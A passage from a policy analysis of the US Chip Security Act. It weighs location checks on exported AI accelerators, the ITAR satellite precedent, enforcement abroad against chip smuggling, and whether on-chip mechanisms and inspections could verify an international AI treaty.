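| American designs with a mechanism | 0 | 85 (42.5%) | 235 (59%) |

Even with such rapid foreign growth, older American chips would still leave a larger gap in coverage than non-American designs after two years. Over a longer period, non-American designs would become the larger gap. If they stayed at 25 per cent of new sales, coverage would approach 75 per cent as the old chips wore out, rather than the 95 per cent that today's design shares suggest.

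The first-year assumption of 15 per cent is far above current sales. The world probably added about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and 15 per cent of that would be 4.5 million, more than eight times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's sales in 2025. But a quarter of new sales within five or ten years is plausible enough to matter for a law meant to last.

A common rule with allies would cover only those non-American chips that allied companies design. In the illustration, foreign designers add 65 units over the two years. If allied companies designed a fifth of them, far more than their present share, the rule would add 13 units and raise coverage from 59 to 62 per cent. Chinese companies would design the other 52 units.

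### Could the mandate itself drive buyers away?

The mandate might lead buyers to prefer foreign chips. Critics wanted to keep several provisions out of the defence bill, including chip security requirements. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress not to harm the AI chip industry. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, makes the most detailed historical case for the worry about foreign chips. He lists half a dozen technologies, from machine tools to drones, in which he thinks US export rules created foreign competitors, and he expects chip controls to do the same. Others most often cite satellites.

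In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708, failed at launch. American companies helped investigate the failure and later paid heavy fines because officials feared they had helped China improve its missiles. Congress responded in the 1998 defence bill by moving commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons exports. According to the law firm Milbank, ITAR covered any foreign product that contained an ITAR-controlled part. A French satellite with one such American part therefore needed US permission, which could rule out a launch on a Chinese rocket.

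In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly without American parts. US manufacturers' share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05, according to a 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Space Review reports a larger fall, from an average of 83 per cent before the rules changed to 50 per cent afterwards, and calls the rules a significant but partial cause. The share depends on which satellites are counted, but US companies lost a good deal of business on either measure.

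It is much less clear how much of that loss the rules caused. The 2007 study attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to ITAR licensing, equal to about 17 per cent of American foreign sales. The Commerce Department's follow-up, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), put losses from export controls at $988 million to $2 billion for 2009–12. Space War's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012) reports an industry association's estimate of $21 billion in lost satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, or about $1.9 billion a year, more than three times the annual figure from the 2007 study.

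The government estimates are based on surveys of American companies, which had an interest in looser rules. In the 2014 survey, 223 companies reported that US regulations had encouraged foreign rivals to offer ITAR-free products, but they were describing other companies' motives. An article in Satellite Today (2000) reported that the whole world market had shrunk from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, and that nobody could say exactly how much of the American decline came from the rules. It also said buyers had come to see American suppliers as harder to buy from.

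*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), a CSIS commentary, goes further and argues that the effect of ITAR is overstated. The American share had reached 69 per cent by 2013, when satellites were still under ITAR. The worst losses coincided with the dot-com collapse, and most satellites launched before 1999 had also been ordered under ITAR. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, Alcatel's successor, had abandoned its ITAR-free range. The US State Department also found that the most profitable of these satellites had contained American parts from suppliers that had failed to get licences.

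The recovery is strong evidence against the gloomiest forecasts. In Satellite Today (2011), William Reinsch, a trade expert, called the lost market share "permanently lost", two years before the American share reached its highest level on record. Hoffner concedes that the share might have been higher still without the rules, and finished satellites are only part of the industry. Lewis says that smaller American component makers left the business after the European Union subsidised replacements for their products. An interviewee in Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) said that foreign companies had learned to make their own radios and star trackers, the instruments a satellite uses to find its orientation. Those losses in components could outlast a recovery in satellite sales.

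### Where chips differ from satellites

A location check burdens sellers much less than a weapons licence does. Under ITAR, officials could refuse a satellite sale or delay it for months. The Chip Security Act would let a seller complete the sale with an audit, a certificate or a software check. Lewis's examples nearly all involve the United States refusing, delaying or restricting a sale, so they are stronger evidence against export controls on chips than against a security requirement.

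Satellite buyers also had alternatives, since European companies were already selling comparable satellites in the 1990s. The main market for ITAR-free satellites was China, where American satellites could not go. A data centre company in Malaysia that dislikes location checks can buy a few thousand Korean inference cards, rent American chips from someone else, or risk US penalties by buying from Huawei. If it bought Korean or Huawei chips, it would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

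Other differences make the chip case more worrying than the satellite case. A satellite lasts about 15 years, but many accelerators are obsolete after three to six, so chip buyers could switch suppliers quickly once a good alternative existed. Location tracking also invites suspicion that a paperwork requirement does not. In July 2025, after American lawmakers called for location checks, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor. Buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might come to share those suspicions if later US rules added operating licences or off-switches.

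The United States would come closest to repeating ITAR if it imposed security requirements on allied chips because they were made with American tools. ITAR applied to French satellites that contained American parts, which led Alcatel to advertise satellites without them. A rule that applied to Rebellions' chips because Samsung makes them with American equipment could likewise lead chipmakers to avoid that equipment. American toolmakers would probably keep most of the business for years, because their products are harder to replace than satellite radios, but they might lose it slowly, as the makers of satellite components did.

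If allied designers became large enough for their chips to matter, Washington would have to choose between leaving them outside the mandate, forcing them into it, and asking Seoul or Tokyo to adopt a compatible rule. A compatible rule is least likely to repeat the satellite episode. It would also be easier to negotiate now, while Rebellions and FuriosaAI are small and want American customers, than after they have started marketing their chips as free of US tracking.

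## Can the United States enforce a mandate abroad without allied governments?

If a chip in Malaysia stops responding to location checks, American officials can demand an explanation, cut off the owner's chip supply and blacklist the company. But only the Malaysian authorities can search the premises or make arrests. The United States can therefore check compliance abroad without host governments only when companies want to keep buying American chips. The most important help would come from countries that smugglers ship through, such as Malaysia and Singapore, rather than from the allies that make chips and chipmaking tools.

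### After the alarm

The checks would produce many false alarms. The roughly 6 million H100-equivalents that went abroad in 2026 would be 2.4 million chips if they were all Blackwells. If one chip in a thousand broke down or lost its connection each month, there would be about 29,000 false alarms a year. Many would come from the same buildings. Owners could clear up most of the alarms with a phone call and a repair record, but the rest would need a visit.

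The designer's auditors can inspect first if the sales contract gives them access. The government's equivalent is the end-use check. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General describes one kind done before the department grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and another done after shipment, to see whether the goods are being used as promised. Export control officers, whom BIS posts to American embassies and consulates, do much of this work. Inside the United States, BIS agents can search premises with a warrant, seize goods and make arrests. Officers abroad have none of these powers and need the consent of both the company and the host government even to inspect the premises.

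The United States can penalize foreign companies whose governments refuse to allow checks. Under a policy that BIS announced in October 2022, if a foreign government delays a check for 60 days, the bureau starts the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, it begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist. But smugglers can remove the chips from a server room in much less than four months.

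| Step | What the United States can do alone | What only the host government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the alarm | Ask the owner and the designer for records | Compel the owner to produce records held locally |
| Visit the site | Send an officer or auditor, if the owner and host allow it | Enter against the owner's wishes |
| Question staff | Interview volunteers, or suspects who travel to the United States | Summon and detain staff |
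| Take the chips | Seize them in the United States | Seize them locally |
| Prosecute | Charge people under US law, and try those it can arrest | Arrest suspects, then extradite them or try them under local law |

### How many inspectors?

BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, according to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). Officers often covered several countries each, and dozens of countries had none. In fiscal year 2024 the officers made more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries, or nearly 130 each if there were 11 of them then too. Those checks covered all kinds of controlled products, not just AI chips.

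In June 2025 the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, wanted to increase its officers abroad from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The bureau's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise the number from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. It would also pay for 290 more enforcement agents within a total budget of $450 million, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. At the 2024 rate of checks per officer, 65 officers could make about 8,300 checks a year, which might be enough to follow up the serious alarms if accelerators became a priority.

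More visits would help only if officers went to the right places and acted on what they found. The inspector general examined checks meant to stop goods from reaching Russia and Belarus, and found weaknesses in how BIS chose shipments, recorded results and completed enforcement cases. Location checks would help BIS choose which buildings to visit by identifying chips that do not respond, but they would not help it complete enforcement cases. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that BIS lacked a long-term workforce plan, although its funded positions had risen from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024.

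### Who caught the smugglers?

American investigators have an easier job when the chips, or the people selling them, are in the United States. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Agents seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Prosecutors say that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Investigators could therefore get much of the evidence with an ordinary search warrant.

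In March 2026 American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Although the chips allegedly ended up abroad, an American court can order an American company to hand over its emails and sales records. Investigators would have a harder time getting records from a distributor in Penang that bought its servers from another distributor in Taipei.

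Singapore has brought its own case. In February 2025, its police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would end up with servers from Dell and Super Micro. The transactions came to about $390 million, and the servers went on to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister said the investigation began with an anonymous tip. The prosecutors didn't need a chip security law, or any law that enforced American export controls, because lying to a supplier to get goods was already a crime in Singapore.

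The allegations against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, involve much more money. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. American officials suspect it of diverting advanced chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the allegation remains unproven. The American investigation concerns diversion, while Singapore is examining whether the company broke local laws, according to Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November 2026 that the country's investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

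The American side of the case moved slowly. Officials had been investigating since 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the Commerce Department passed the case to the Justice Department late in 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the investigators. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Commerce needs no foreign government's permission to blacklist a company, so the lack of an agreement with Singapore doesn't explain the delay. Singapore's help matters more for examining the servers and questioning the staff. Since the blacklisted companies include subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, investigators may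 need help from those governments too.

### The threat of losing supply

Blacklisting works without foreign police because it acts on suppliers. Anyone who wants to send a listed company goods covered by US export law needs a licence, which the US Commerce Department usually refuses, and spare parts become harder to get. Commerce can also fine companies that want to keep doing business with Americans. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026) reports multimillion-dollar fines on the American firms Cadence and Applied Materials and the German firm Exyte.

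How much the threat of losing American chips deters a cloud company depends on what future chips are worth to it. Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur buys 1,000 Blackwells for $37 million and can sell them in China for 50 per cent more, a gain of $18.5 million. If losing its American supply would cost it $15 million a year in profit for three years, or $45 million in total, then smuggling loses money on average when the chance of getting caught is above about 41 per cent, leaving aside fines and prison. If chips became plentiful and rental prices fell, access might be worth only $5 million a year, or $15 million over three years. The company would then profit from smuggling even if it were certain to lose its supply.

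The chip shortage also makes the threat more credible, because Nvidia can sell a refused customer's chips to somebody else. Once Nvidia has chips to spare, each refusal will cost it a sale, and it may want more proof before it acts. Customers would also have less to fear if they could turn to a good second-hand market or a serious foreign supplier. For now the threat is probably strong enough to make established cloud companies install tracking software and answer questions. It does little against a front company set up to buy a single shipment, which has no future supply to lose and may turn out to be only an empty office when officials visit.

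The threat also depends on Washington's willingness to carry it out. Megaspeed was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025, according to Reuters reporting cited in Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026). In 2025 BIS wrote a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, which would have made it harder to dodge a listing by using a subsidiary. Less than two months later it postponed the rule until 10 November 2026 in response to trade talks with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026). An agreement with allies wouldn't have prevented the postponement, though it might have left another government free to act while Washington held back.

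### Licensing foreign data centres

Since 19 November 2026, Commerce has also regulated what foreign data centres do with their chips. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give a company headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

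The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator that starts renting this much computing power to a Chinese company must get authorisation, even if it installed the chips earlier, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that operators already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Their deadline is therefore mid-February 2027.

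Suppliers have to do much of the checking, including asking whether a data centre's customers have owners in the restricted countries. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator in Johor must therefore choose between keeping its customers' names secret and getting more American chips. This is a clever use of the threat to withhold chips, and no official has to visit, but it relies on honest records. A Chinese company could also try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres. That would be awkward for training one large model but workable for running many copies of a smaller one.

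The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Commerce considers especially prone to diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report to Commerce every month. The licence requirement should settle most of the doubt about whether US controls cover a GPU that travels straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. It should also help inspectors, because Commerce can make site access a condition of the licence.

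A legal challenge could weaken the rule, because BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had backed a bill that would have given it that authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Congress may resolve this. The AI Overwatch Act, which was in the Senate's version of the defence bill, now includes provisions on Chinese access to overseas data centres, The Korea Times reports.

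The Commerce Department may also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or blacklistings, The Vanguard USA reports. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Malaysian officials could then compare those disclosures with Nvidia's sales records, but the United States could use them only if Malaysia shared them.

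### Who would host the servers?

The landmark servers for ping-based checks need only a rack, power and a good network connection. Nvidia, an American cloud company or the independent body that CSET recommends could rent space for them in commercial data centres. No treaty is necessary unless the host country bans the practice.

If one country banned the servers, a server in a neighbouring country could sometimes replace them, as one in Singapore could for Johor. This wouldn't work close to China. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a server in Japan couldn't tell whether a chip was on Taiwan's west coast or in Fujian. If the nearest server to Hanoi were in Bangkok, about 1,000 kilometres away, even the fastest possible reply from a chip in Hanoi couldn't rule out that the chip was in part of Yunnan, in southern China. Washington would need Taiwan and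 Vietnam to tolerate servers on their territory, or it would have to rely on inspections there.

### What allied export laws can do

CSIS (2025) compared the export control powers of US allies in March 2025. It divided these powers into four types: list-based controls on particular goods, end-user controls on particular buyers, end-use controls on particular purposes, and services controls on work such as technical assistance. Most of the powers came from agreements meant to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction (WMD).

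| | List-based | End-user | End-use | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EU list, plus national additions such as chipmaking tools | None, apart from sanctions | WMD, military and cyber surveillance | WMD and some military uses |
| Germany | EU list, plus 20 national items | None, apart from sanctions | WMD, military and cyber surveillance | WMD and some military uses |
| Japan | International lists, plus national additions such as chipmaking tools | Organisations linked to WMD | WMD | WMD |
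| South Korea | International lists; a 2024 amendment may allow others | Based on UN sanctions | WMD | WMD |
| Taiwan | Lists based on EU controls, plus special lists for some countries | Its own list of companies and people | WMD | None under export law |

Some of these powers have since grown. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted companies in June 2025. Three months earlier, CSIS had found no ally publicly going that far. Japan widened its controls on goods that could help make conventional weapons in October 2025. The following month, the EU expanded its common list to include some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment that Russia had kept off the international lists.

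Even so, none of the four types of power would let an official in Taipei do much about a missing chip in Johor. The allies have no real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so their controls mostly stop working once goods have left. For example, CSIS notes that when Japan tightened controls in 2019 on chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea. Taiwan could require a license for every accelerator exported to Malaysia, and that might expose some fake buyers, but its law would have little power over a Malaysian company that later sold the chips to China.

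Allied action can also come too late. Japan and the Netherlands announced controls on chipmaking tools in March 2023 but didn't enforce them until July and September, respectively. China's imports of these tools reached $5 billion in June and July of that year, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. Smugglers would have a similar opportunity if the United States waited for allied laws before enforcing its own.

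A lack of legal powers is often less of an obstacle than it seems. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing laws to impose restrictions they had thought would need new ones. In July 2025, Malaysia also used an existing trade law to require companies to get a permit and give the authorities at least 30 days' notice before exporting or transshipping high-performance AI chips of American origin. A trader in Johor who sends such chips to China without a permit now risks prosecution in Malaysia, where the police can search his warehouse.

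## Would a US mandate be enough to verify a treaty?

A US mandate would not be enough to verify a treaty. It would help American officials monitor chips that American companies export, but the parties to a treaty would have to check one another, including the United States. China would have little reason to trust reports from chips that American companies designed under an American law, and most of the records that could expose a false report are in Taiwan and South Korea. The sixth premise, that the parties to a later treaty would accept the result, therefore fails. It is less clear what the allies would need to do, because inspectors could do much of the verification without common rules on what goes into a chip.

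### Who has to believe the answer?

Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department wants to know whether a GPU sold to a Malaysian company is still in Malaysia. The department chooses the method and judges the results, and it doesn't have to convince anyone else. If the United States and China agreed not to train AI models above a certain size, China would want to know what American companies were doing with their chips in Virginia, and the United States would want to know what Huawei's chips were being used for in Guizhou. The Act's mechanisms would cover neither group of chips, so they would miss most of what Chinese inspectors would want to check.

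Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that other countries do not have to trust a mechanism for enforcing one country's export controls, although trust would help trade. They write that a mechanism for verifying a treaty, however, is of little use unless the other side trusts it.

A government violating a treaty would also be far more capable than a smuggler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that violators are governments that possess the chips and may spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. It aims to make violations vastly more expensive, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. A smuggler gives up when cheating costs more than the chips are worth, but a government might continue if it expected AI to decide the balance of power.

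When officials look for smuggled chips, the designer and the government work together against the chip's owner. For a chip in Virginia, the owner, the designer and the company that signs the chip's certificate would all be on the same side as the government, which has power over all three. Suppose Washington wanted to hide 50,000 accelerators. It could secretly order the designer to certify 50,000 keys for cheap computers in a registered data centre in Virginia. Those computers would pass every location check while the real accelerators trained a banned model somewhere else. A smuggler would have to bribe a technician to do the same. There is no sign that any government plans such a fraud, but treaty verification should not depend on good faith.

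### The H20 dispute

Nvidia could probably build what the bill requires. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, according to Foster, the company's representatives told him so in private, although they put nothing in writing. But a mechanism that works can still fail to convince a foreign government, as Nvidia found in 2025 with the H20.

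On 31 July that year, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia and demanded that it explain the H20's "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting documents (Fortune, 2025). The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), gave two reasons for concern: American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Neither reason was a finding about the H20 itself. Deutsche Welle's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* connects the lawmakers' call with the location verification bill that Cotton had introduced in May. A bill that Congress had not passed therefore helped put an existing product under suspicion.

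Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Within a week it published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, stating that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote this answer, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). His government background is unlikely to have made the denial more persuasive in Beijing.

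The summons is only modest evidence of real distrust. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. The timing also suggests a commercial motive. Washington had let Nvidia resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier, and Deutsche Welle cites a Reuters report from that week that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC. If Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, it could have used a security complaint as an excuse.

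Even an insincere suspicion could cause trouble for a treaty. Nvidia could deny having a backdoor but could not prove that it had none, because outsiders cannot inspect the whole design. A party that wanted to leave a treaty or delay an inspection could make the same complaint, and it would be just as hard to answer. Nvidia has since made that complaint easier to raise by requiring some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software. The customer installs that software, so it does not contradict Reber's denial, but it does confirm that the company can track its chips. In July 2026, when lawmakers moved to put three measures on chips and China into the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

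Few new chips in China would carry a mechanism required by US law, because Nvidia now officially sells almost no chips there. To verify China's compliance, the United States would need a mechanism that works on Huawei's accelerators, and Congress cannot order Huawei to install one.

### Routes to a design that rivals trust

Aarne and Petrie's proposal is the most detailed answer to the trust problem. It is the sealed enclosure with a second chip, a "guarantee processor", that checks how the accelerator is used. They think an international body would eventually have to set one standard design for it. The body would probably start with an interim standard assembled from existing technology, which would be better than nothing. It could then reach a permanent standard by building trust in existing designs, jointly making a new one, or combining parts from rival blocs.

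Starting from existing designs would be quickest, and a US mandate might already have put some of them into use. But commercial security modules are often closely tied to the maker's other technology, so governments would find it hard to get a rival company to copy only the security part. Chip companies also hurry their products to market, and buyers can't easily judge how secure those products are. Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would avoid much of this trouble. Even then, one country's experts might suspect that another country had planted a weakness too subtle to find. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was a method of generating random numbers, which chips use to make their secret keys.

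In a joint design, engineers from rival countries would have to justify every choice to one another, so it would be much harder to slip in a weakness. Aarne and Petrie consider joint design most useful for the enclosure. Mathematicians can check a processor's logic fairly well after the fact, but no comparable method can prove that a seal will resist drills and probes.

If the two sides could not work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Both processors would do the same calculations, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need protection that both sides trusted, perhaps from nested enclosures made by different blocs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that doubling the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost would not make the approach unworkable. For a $37,000 Blackwell, the cost would rise from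 $1,850 to $3,700. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want a seal that the other couldn't break. Aarne and Petrie don't think a similar exchange would work for the guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw might let one bloc restrict the other's computing.

| Route | Why rivals might trust it | What it needs from allied producers |
|---|---|---|
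| One standard design | Every party uses the same published design | The same standard in chips that allied companies design |
| Trust in existing designs | Experts from all sides review each design choice | Nothing at the design stage |
| A jointly made design | Rivals justify each choice to one another | Perhaps engineers and suppliers for the enclosure |
| Redundant designs | Each bloc's part checks the other's | Plants willing to fit a rival bloc's parts |

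The United States and China could settle most of the design questions between themselves, but they would have to include allied producers in deciding which chips need the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie point out that no technical measure would stop a country with its own chip industry from making accelerators without a guarantee processor, so the producing countries would have to keep renegotiating the performance threshold. If a treaty covered Nvidia's H100 but not the Rebel100, a Korean chip of about the same speed, a party that wanted to cheat could buy the Rebel100 instead.

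Every route also depends on what happens in the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose locking the equipment that makes guarantee processors to the approved design, so that any change would need the international body's permission. Someone other than the manufacturer would test the chips, with batches assigned to test sites at random. Cameras would monitor the plants, and each major bloc might keep a person on site at all times.

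Testers would also examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, in great detail. If an attacker has slipped *n* altered chips into production and testers pick each chip with probability *p*, the chance that they pick at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a sampling rate of one in 1,000, that chance is about 10 per cent for 100 altered chips, 63 per cent for 1,000 and more than 99 per cent for 5,000. If a government needed thousands of altered chips for a secret training run, testers would probably pick at least one. But a government that wanted to smuggle a powerful model out of a protected data centre might need to alter only one device, which sampling would almost certainly miss. If the examination destroyed the sampled chips, a production run of a million Blackwells would lose 1,000 of them, worth about $37 million.

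Congress could impose the agreed design on American designers, but it can't put a Chinese observer in a Taiwanese plant.

### The mechanisms that treaties most need are the least ready

Most of the on-chip mechanisms for a treaty do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and then judges how well each would suit different kinds of regulation. Six make up the core of treaty verification:

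- meters on the chip that count its calculations;
- cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model;
- reports from a sealed guarantee processor;
- off-switches built into the hardware;
- physical inspection;
- controls on the supply chain, such as monitoring chip factories.

The meters, proofs, guarantee processors and off-switches all still need research and development. Inspection is already possible, as is monitoring the construction of chip factories. Most of the treaty mechanisms that exist today therefore require someone to let an inspector into a building.

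Ansari estimates that the immature mechanisms would take six to eight years or more to come into wide use. This combines CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development with another four years for enough new chips to replace the old ones. If work began in January 2027, they would be in wide use between 2033 and 2035. Ansari guesses that by about 2032 chipmaking could be too widespread for governments to impose such mechanisms, though it could stay concentrated until about 2036.

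These ratings and dates are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and the four years for deployment may be too pessimistic. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip had the mechanism, older chips would provide only about 15 per cent of the total after two years. But they would still amount to tens of millions of H100-equivalents, and a treaty that ignored them would be easy to evade.

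The security standard may also be less demanding than it sounds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes that chips should show evidence of tampering rather than resist every attack, because even a government could not afford to open and edit thousands of chips one by one. The more serious danger is that a government could corrupt the design or the factory, which would affect an entire production run. This is another reason why access to the plants in Taiwan matters more than taking apart finished chips in the United States.

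### Counting chips as they leave the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten divide treaty verification into three problems: preventing violations at monitored data centres, making sure every new chip goes to a monitored data centre, and finding existing hidden chips. They sorted the policies in eight earlier proposals by problem and found that the proposals focus more on monitored data centres than on new or hidden chips.

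New chips are the easiest part of a treaty to verify, because nearly all of them depend on TSMC and three memory makers. Inspectors would also have far fewer factories to watch than data centres to search. Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate leading AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. A government could not easily build a secret factory, because the plants that make today's leading chips are too large and complex to hide.

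The following count, with invented numbers, shows what tracking would involve for one model of accelerator over one year.

| Step in the illustration | Units | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|
| Units packaged | 1,000,000 | The packager, in Taiwan |
| Units that failed testing (2 per cent) | 20,000 | The packager or a test company, in Taiwan |
| Good units | 980,000 | Calculated from the two lines above |
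| Units shipped to customers | 950,000 | The designer, in the United States |
| Units missing | 30,000 | |

If each unit equals one H100, the missing chips would need about 30 megawatts of power, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts for a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 30 per cent of that rate, 30,000 of them would take about 31 hours to reach 10^24 operations, the training limit in the strictest of the draft treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. They would take about three and a half years to reach 10^27, the limit in the loosest drafts.

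The gap might have an innocent explanation. The 30,000 units are only about 11 days of output for a plant that packages a million a year, so they might be sitting in a warehouse. To find out, a verifier would have to track individual serial numbers over time. The packager could also hide the gap by falsely reporting that 5 per cent of the units had failed, which would lower the number of good units to 950,000. Inspectors would therefore have to see the rejected units or watch the packager destroy them.

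A verifier with only American records would see 950,000 chips shipped and no sign that any were missing. The Commerce Department could get the other figures, because the bill would let it demand information from manufacturers and Nvidia presumably knows how many units it paid for. The United States would then know about the gap, but China would have to trust the US figure. To check that figure, China or an international body would need the count directly from the packager, and Taiwan decides whether foreign inspectors can see the packager's books and scrap bins.

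South Korean records could show whether the Taiwanese ones had been falsified. If each unit carried eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, as a Blackwell does, the 30,000 missing units would have used 240,000 stacks. Export statistics, which give totals by value and weight, would be too coarse to reveal a gap of 3 per cent, but the memory makers know how many stacks they sent to each customer. Taiwan and South Korea could provide these records without any new features on the chips.

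Smuggling makes it harder to tell why chips are missing. A government that had diverted 30,000 chips to a secret data centre could say that criminals had taken them. Aarne and Petrie observe that this excuse works only if chips regularly go missing. A US export mandate may therefore help a treaty most by reducing smuggling, which would make the excuse less believable.

The United States would also need the same count from the plants that make Huawei's chips, and no American or allied law could open those plants to inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The last resort they describe is to halt chip production, which only the Taiwanese government could order in Taiwan.

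### Could inspectors manage without common chip rules?

There is a good case that a treaty doesn't need common on-chip requirements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argued in November 2024 that physical inspection could begin at once, whereas secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away. Each country would declare its AI data centres and list the chips in them. Inspectors would visit, check a random sample against the list, and leave cameras to show if anybody moved a chip. Governments could make this easier by gathering AI chips, whoever owned them, into a few sites.

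Inspectors could also learn something about what the chips were doing by measuring a data centre's power use and network traffic, or by re-running part of a declared job to see whether it gave the declared result. They could limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 could have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside, which would be enough to answer users' questions but too slow for the group to join a large training run. If doubts remained, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the chips switched off, since it is easier to confirm that a machine is off than to find out what it is computing.

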